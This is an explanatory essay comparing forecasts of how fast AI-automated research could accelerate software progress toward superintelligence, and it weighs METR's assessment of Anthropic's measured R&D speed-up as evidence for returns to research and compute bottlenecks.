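Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that, starting from AI that already does all the work of AI research, software improvements alone would produce about three years' worth of progress within a year. They illustrate three years of progress with the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Both jumps happened below the level of expert researchers, so they give little indication of what AI could do after a similar jump from a much higher starting point.

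### From effective compute to ability

For a more concrete picture, Davidson and Houlden draw on Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* In it, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold rise in effective compute would give a company three times as many copies of its AI researchers, and that each copy would think 1.25 times as fast and rank 20 times higher in its profession. Going from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold rise in rank. For AI that is already better than everyone, Greenblatt extends the ranking by imagining the best person from ten Earths, then from a hundred, and so on.

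Six years of progress is a millionfold rise in effective compute. By Greenblatt's rule, that means roughly 1,000 times as many copies, four times the speed and a rise in rank of about eight orders of magnitude. In Davidson and Houlden's example, a company starts with 30,000 AIs that match top human experts and think 30 times as fast as people. It ends up with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as people.

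To express the gain in ability, they assume that the median technical employee of a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world. The gap in rank between that employee and the best human is then three orders of magnitude, so eight orders of magnitude equal about 2.7 such gaps. Each AI would be almost three times as far above the best human as the best human is above the median employee.

This example covers six years of progress, while the headline forecast covers three. It also starts from AI that matches top experts, whereas ASARA only matches the company's average researcher. Davidson and Houlden rank that average researcher about a hundredfold below the top. Applying the same rule to ASARA and three years of progress gives about 800,000 AIs that think 60 times as fast as people. They would surpass the best human researcher by a little over half the gap between that researcher and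 the median employee.

Greenblatt calls the post "more speculative and confusing" than his usual work, and he doubts that rank is the right measure far above human level. He prefers to measure ability in standard deviations within a profession, and guesses that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 1.2. His main evidence is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, beat it by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on several exams. The relation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold rise, and the training of a Go program suggests 2 to 4.

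If each tenfold rise adds one standard deviation of ability, three years of progress would add about the difference in ability between an AI company's median employee and its best few, and six times that if each rise adds six. Greenblatt also warns that extra ability might stop being useful only a little beyond the human range, even in fields where the best people are far more productive than the rest.

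In Davidson and Houlden's model, six years of progress is 48 doublings of software. The extra copies and speed in their example account for only about a quarter of these doublings. The rest have to come from greater ability, which is the hardest kind of improvement to measure.

### AI 2027's takeoff in years of progress

Greenblatt's guess also lets Davidson and Houlden compare their forecast with AI 2027's, which isn't expressed in years of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined four milestones and estimated how long people would take to get from each one to the next without AI and with a fixed stock of chips. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone, and simulated the dates.

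| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Time to the next milestone for people alone | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | | 2,000 |

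A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers. Artificial superintelligence is better than the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

The 19 years come from a calculation about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people need 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the median researcher and another 5 to match the best, so the total grows 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. The next step in ability is twice as large, so the total must grow 1.5-fold twice more, to about 34 years, which takes another 19. If going from the median to the best took 10 years instead of 5, the next step would take 60. This sensitivity is why the 80% interval for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

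Davidson and Houlden treat the superhuman coder as roughly equivalent to ASARA. In their conversion, explained in a footnote, ASARA needs a hundredfold rise in rank to match the best human researcher, then two further rises of three orders of magnitude each to reach the superintelligent AI researcher. Greenblatt's rule equates the total of eight orders of magnitude with six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or six years of progress. On this basis, AI 2027's median forecast is about six years of progress in eight months.

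Davidson and Houlden conclude that their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast. This comparison includes the five months leading up to artificial superintelligence. If those months bring another four years of progress, AI 2027's forecast is ten years of progress in 13 months. That is close to ten years in one year, which happens in 18% of the model's simulations. Davidson and Houlden give no basis for the extra four years.

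The six years may also be too high. Under Greenblatt's rule, six orders of magnitude of effective compute yield greater ability, 1,000 times as many copies and four times the speed. The superintelligent AI researcher needs that greater ability, but no more copies or speed than the superhuman coder, so a company that put all its software gains into ability could presumably reach it with less progress. On the steepest estimates of how ability rises with effective compute, AI 2027's first eight months might contain only a year or two of progress, which would make its forecast slower than Davidson and Houlden's median run.

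AI 2027's speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 measure something different from Davidson and Houlden's initial range of 2 to 32. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare AI's research speed with that of people working on the same problems at the same time, when most of the easy improvements are gone. Davidson and Houlden compare the pace of software progress with its pace from 2020 to 2024. One year into their median run, software is improving only 5.4 times as fast as it did then, but the equations imply that AI is doing the research roughly 12,000 times as fast as the original human staff could.

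The dates in the table depend on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later clarified in *AI 2027* that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These checks cover the period before automation, so they don't yet test how fast progress would be afterwards.

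### Comparing the strength of the feedback loop

Several of these forecasts rest on the same quantity, the returns to research (r), though they report different results. One way to compare them is by how long AI takes to double the speed-up it provides over people working alone.

If r is 2, the speed-up doubles each time total research grows 1.4-fold, measured in years of work by people alone. AI that is twice as fast gets through 1.4 times the work in 0.7 times the time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The central estimates in each forecast then give:

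| Forecast | r, or its equivalent | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | 1.2 at the start | 0.89 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| GovAI, September 2026 | 1.4 | 0.82 |

AI 2027 is faster than Davidson and Houlden's median largely because it uses a higher r. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose that value because they give more weight to jumps in the quality of AI researchers.

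The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate. Its December 2025 model divides takeoff into three stages. First, AI automates coding. Next, AI's research taste rises to the level of the best human researcher. Finally, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The table's ratio of 1.2 covers only improvements in research taste, not extra coding or chips. Taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last in 38% of the model's simulations. In 17%, the doublings speed up at least as much as in AI 2027, where the ratio is about 0.7. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which includes feedback from every kind of software improvement, the corresponding shares are 58% and about 25%.

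Some of the disagreement is about method. The AI Futures Project thinks taste would drive an explosion and considers extra parallel workers a much less natural unit. It estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. Davidson and Houlden started from the growth of software efficiency and converted everything into extra workers. The AI Futures Project's approach avoids that conversion but depends on scarce data on the value of better taste.

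Even with this weaker loop, the AI Futures Model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median, about twice Davidson and Houlden's figure. (The share of simulations in which taste alone accelerates progress is also 38%, by coincidence.) One likely reason for the higher figure is that the AI Futures Model lets the company's chip supply keep growing, while Davidson and Houlden hold it fixed. The two comparisons also define AI 2027's takeoff differently, since the AI Futures Model uses the milestones themselves and Davidson and Houlden use their own rough conversion.

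Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within one year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy, and because a company with abundant labour could shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. The three-year estimate rose much more because these changes take time to have an effect.

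The forecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo forecasts a slightly faster takeoff than before, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### A slow start or an immediate jump

GovAI's estimate that the pace would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation comes from a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, including Davidson and Eth. The estimate assumes that r stays between 1.2 and 1.9.

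The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, which matches the recent pace, and each later doubling takes less time. By the ninth doubling, after about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start. Software progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks.

Over the 17 months, though, software makes only as much progress as it would in about 40 months at today's pace. In Davidson and Houlden's unit, which also counts the usual growth in chips, that is 1.7 years of progress, well short of the 4.4 years their median run makes in 12 months. GovAI's calculation starts at today's pace, with no immediate jump when AI takes over the research. An eightfold jump, Davidson and Houlden's median, would cut the 17 months to about two.

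GovAI keeps r constant and sets no ceiling, so infinitely many further doublings would fit into the seven weeks after the ninth, though GovAI acknowledges that r must eventually fall below 1. In Davidson and Houlden's median run, by contrast, r starts falling at once, and the pace never rises more than a third above its initial level. GovAI's result shows how quickly progress could become very fast if returns stayed at their past level, but it doesn't forecast how much progress a company would make.

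Greenblatt's own forecast is closer to Davidson and Houlden's. His median is a gain of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute in the first year after full automation. He counts this as five years of progress because he puts recent growth at 15-fold a year instead of tenfold. He also assumes a stronger starting point than ASARA, with 20,000 AIs that think 50 times as fast as people and roughly match the world's tenth-best AI research scientist.

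### Days, decades and the chance of getting there

Older forecasts allowed for much faster explosions. According to Davidson and Houlden, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was uncertain in 2014 how quickly AI would go from human-level to superintelligent, but found days or weeks plausible. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued for an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, while Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on recent machine learning data.

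Davidson and Houlden's model allows an explosion lasting days or weeks. With every input at its most favourable value, software makes ten years of progress in about 11 days. Such runs are very rare in the simulation because they need extreme values for several inputs at once. The model can't produce an explosion lasting seconds, because even at the highest initial speed-up the first doubling takes almost three days. That limit comes from the range they chose for the speed-up.

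Other forecasts also account for the chance that full automation happens soon. In the November 2026 podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about an intelligence explosion that would produce, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert. Patel summarises Erdil's probability as about 20% and Kokotajlo's as above 50%. Davidson and Houlden's percentages apply only once ASARA exists, so someone could accept them all and still think an explosion before 2029 unlikely.

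The forecasts also differ in how much progress they involve. By Greenblatt's rule, ASARA would need only about a year and a half of progress to match the best human AI researcher. In the conversation, Erdil described a much larger event, a loop that runs for many orders of magnitude and produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a 12 to 18% chance of ten years of progress in six months, and only after full automation.

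Taken literally, Erdil's remarks are therefore at least as bullish as they are about the largest explosions, even though Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that a shortage of compute would stop one early. But Erdil was speaking loosely, so the exact comparison doesn't mean much. Erdil still thinks there is too little evidence for a strong software loop to justify high confidence, and says this is the main disagreement with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

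## Acceleration measured at Anthropic and what it says about the model

Most of the data behind these forecasts come from years when people did nearly all AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides newer evidence. It estimates how much faster Anthropic has been improving its models and how much of the speedup is due to AI.

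### What METR found

METR assigned a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people to Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It saw records of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

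Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

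Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration is not real. Mowshowitz observes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models, however, make that argument much harder to defend, and including them raises an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

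Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

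Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence could support the case more strongly than the benchmark index does, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own figures were similar. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

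### Why a doubled pace does not reveal r

METR measured a partial speed-up, with people still in charge of the research and compute still growing. Davidson and Houlden's model starts after full automation and holds compute fixed. We can compare the two using the model's assumption that software normally supplies half of all progress. If the index rises in step with effective compute, a doubled overall pace means software is improving three times as fast as before (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

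Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would mean software progress is 2.4 times as fast as before. This supports the allowance Davidson and Houlden made for gains from earlier systems.

The measured acceleration is much weaker evidence about the returns to research (r). Suppose Anthropic began the year with 100 researcher-years of work behind it and would normally have added another 100. Its cumulative effort would have doubled once, producing r doublings of software. Tripling that progress to 3r doublings would require cumulative effort to double three times, to 800. Anthropic would therefore have to add 700 researcher-years that year instead of 100, whether r is 0.5 or 2.

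Estimating r from the speed-up therefore also requires knowing how much research effort grew. Even then, the estimate would be for a period of growing compute, so it would need the same uncertain correction for fixed chips as the older estimates.

### Davidson's reading, stage by stage

In *Updates from METR report*, published on 18 November, Davidson (2026) says he thinks the assessment is strong evidence that full automation is near, because AI already speeds up research more than he had realised and is improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards on fixed compute. He bases this second judgement on a feedback loop with three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort leads to better models.

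#### From better models to more labour

Davidson revises this stage the most. Quality-adjusted research labour seems to have grown very quickly while benchmark scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He would have expected that much progress to add far less labour.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much labour AI must have added. Training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so for overall progress to go twice as fast, algorithms must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown 4- to 9-fold. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the labour needed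 today to perhaps 10 times the unassisted level.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is close to the tenfold estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain.

Cotra also stresses that a tenfold boost is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, which is different from having a team ten times the size. Davidson and Houlden also distinguish researchers' speed from their number in their equations. At their median values, tripling the pace of software progress takes either researchers who work 9 times as fast or about 39 times as many researchers at the old speed.

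It is unclear whether this stage would stay as strong after full automation. Some of the recent gain probably came from AI taking over tasks that people used to do, such as writing the code for experiments. Once AI does everything, further gains can come only from doing the same tasks better, faster or more cheaply. But people still slow down part of the work, and full automation would remove that delay.

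#### From more labour to more research effort

Davidson makes only a minor revision here. Progress sped up even though training compute grew no faster, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without extra chips. He finds it more plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, and the assessment doesn't test that possibility.

The formula from his 2025 note on compute bottlenecks shows why. It gives the pace of research when labour grows but compute does not, and it ignores duplicated effort. The table compares a tenfold increase in labour, which is Cotra's estimate for today, with the 900-fold increase that defines ASARA.

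| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 |

The paces in the middle column are too close together to distinguish using METR's data, but those in the last column differ by a factor of 15. A company could therefore measure the speed-up from a tenfold boost quite accurately and still have little idea what full automation would do.

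The table also assumes that compute for experiments stayed constant, and at Anthropic it probably didn't. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company scales research compute by the same factor, the pace of progress rises by that factor too, and labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Applying this share to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI. AI alone would then have made overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.7.

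Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, without a record of what the company did. The real increase could have been smaller, because chips are scarce and a company may have to take them from paying customers. Still, METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle how much research compute grew, because a company can expand its experiments without training its largest models on more chips. If Tadepalli is right, part of the measured speed-up would not have happened with a fixed stock of chips, and even Davidson's small revision is too large.

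METR also saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in this assessment, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson takes the finding as slight evidence against the worry that progress depends on algorithms that help only at larger scale.

#### From research effort to better models

Davidson thinks a given amount of research effort has produced somewhat more progress than he expected, because METR believes that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. This revision depends on the one he made for labour, because if AI didn't add much labour, the faster progress needs another explanation, most obviously that research became more productive.

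In the example of the 100 researcher-years, suppose AI had helped less and the year had added only 300 instead of 700. Cumulative effort would then have doubled twice instead of three times, and software progress could have tripled only if r had risen to 1.5 times its old value. Davidson allows that a sceptic could avoid both conclusions if hiring or compute for experiments had grown much faster than before.

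He concludes that the assessment is definitely evidence for accelerating progress, though not overwhelming, and that "it could still go either way". He gives no new probability. As an illustration, if the evidence raised the model's median r from 1.2 to 1.5 and left the width of the range unchanged, the chance that progress initially accelerates would rise from 58% to 68%.

### From a faster pace to an explosion in 2027

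The AI Futures Project drew a stronger conclusion from the same assessment. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts in which even the most aggressive of their model's distributions, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. They were surprised, as was Greenblatt, who according to Mowshowitz had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

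Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods to reach these dates.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
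|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the boost that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

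The methods agree fairly well, but they all rely heavily on about a year of data from one company. The February date is the least convincing. The original model gave a speed-up this large a very low probability, so the runs that match it come from the edge of the model's distribution. If the model is wrong in some more basic way, selecting those runs won't correct it. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the forecast moves later when the runs must also match a second estimate, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

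Most of these methods forecast when AI could take over the research, and some continue the recent trend without including further acceleration from automation. They are therefore evidence mainly about when Davidson and Houlden's scenario might begin, and much less about whether r would be above 1 once it did. Davidson largely agrees with the AI Futures Project that automation is closer than it seemed, but describes himself as less bullish about what follows.

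Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. From the public text, Cotra judges that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, with AI plausibly the cause. Better AI makes researchers faster, so the next improvement arrives sooner. If the acceleration compounds in this way, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

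The extrapolation assumes that each round of improvement adds enough labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, which is the same as assuming that r is above 1. The assessment doesn't establish this. Cotra's own calculation accounts for the growing difficulty by assigning part of the estimated tenfold boost to sustaining the faster pace.

### The case that the loop is still too weak

The science fiction author and futurist Ramez Naam reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), published in September before METR's assessment came out. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

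Naam argues that benchmark scores overstate how well AI handles real research, and that large benchmark gains bring sharply diminishing practical returns. Naam also argues that companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. If ideas keep getting harder to find, better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data available at the time.

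METR's assessment weakens this last point the most. A doubled pace is a clear change at one leading company, though not runaway acceleration, and part of it shows up only in unreleased models. The argument about resources holds up better. Training compute did not grow faster, but if Tadepalli is right, compute for experiments did. METR's main result also concerns well-specified tasks, so it does not resolve Naam's doubt about less tidy research.

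A loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself. But if Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, the formula in Forethought's speed-up calculator implies that the loop would speed up progress by only 11 to 25%, far less than METR's figures suggest. Naam's estimate and METR's figures could still be compatible if most of the recent speed-up is a temporary effect of a sudden increase in labour. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration implies a gap of about 1.7-fold, much smaller than Naam's.

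Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and asks for better data.

### The data that companies have not published

Better measurements of a few quantities could narrow every input to Davidson and Houlden's model.

| Input | Company data that would help |
|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | Software gains every few months, from training with old and new algorithms on the same compute, together with the growth in human labour, AI labour and compute for experiments over the same months |
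| Parallel-labour parameter (p) | How much faster projects went when a company added many more AI agents but no chips |
| Substitution between labour and compute | The number and size of experiments, and what happened to teams whose share of the chips changed |
| Initial speed-up | The time that comparable research projects take with and without AI, and the share of work that AI completes alone |
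| Distance to the ceiling | How capable a model the best current methods can produce with the compute of much older training runs |

The first row matters most, because the forecast of three years of progress in one year depends mainly on r. The software gains and the growth in effort have to be measured over the same months at the same company.

Some of these data already exist. According to METR's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic shared metrics on each type of training, the compute each type used, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic said it made redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The commercial objection is real, since a detailed record of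 which changes made training more efficient would also help a competitor, but totals for labour and compute would reveal less.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. The first and third would help estimate the speed-up and inform the dispute over research compute. None of them tracks how quickly software improves, so they would not be enough to estimate r.

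Benchmarks may also become less useful for this purpose. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve.

Even complete records from today's companies would describe research with a growing supply of chips. A company could come closer to the model's scenario by holding one research team's compute fixed for several months while its AI systems kept improving. If the team's software gains kept accelerating without using better models from the rest of the company, that would be direct evidence of a loop that can accelerate without new chips.
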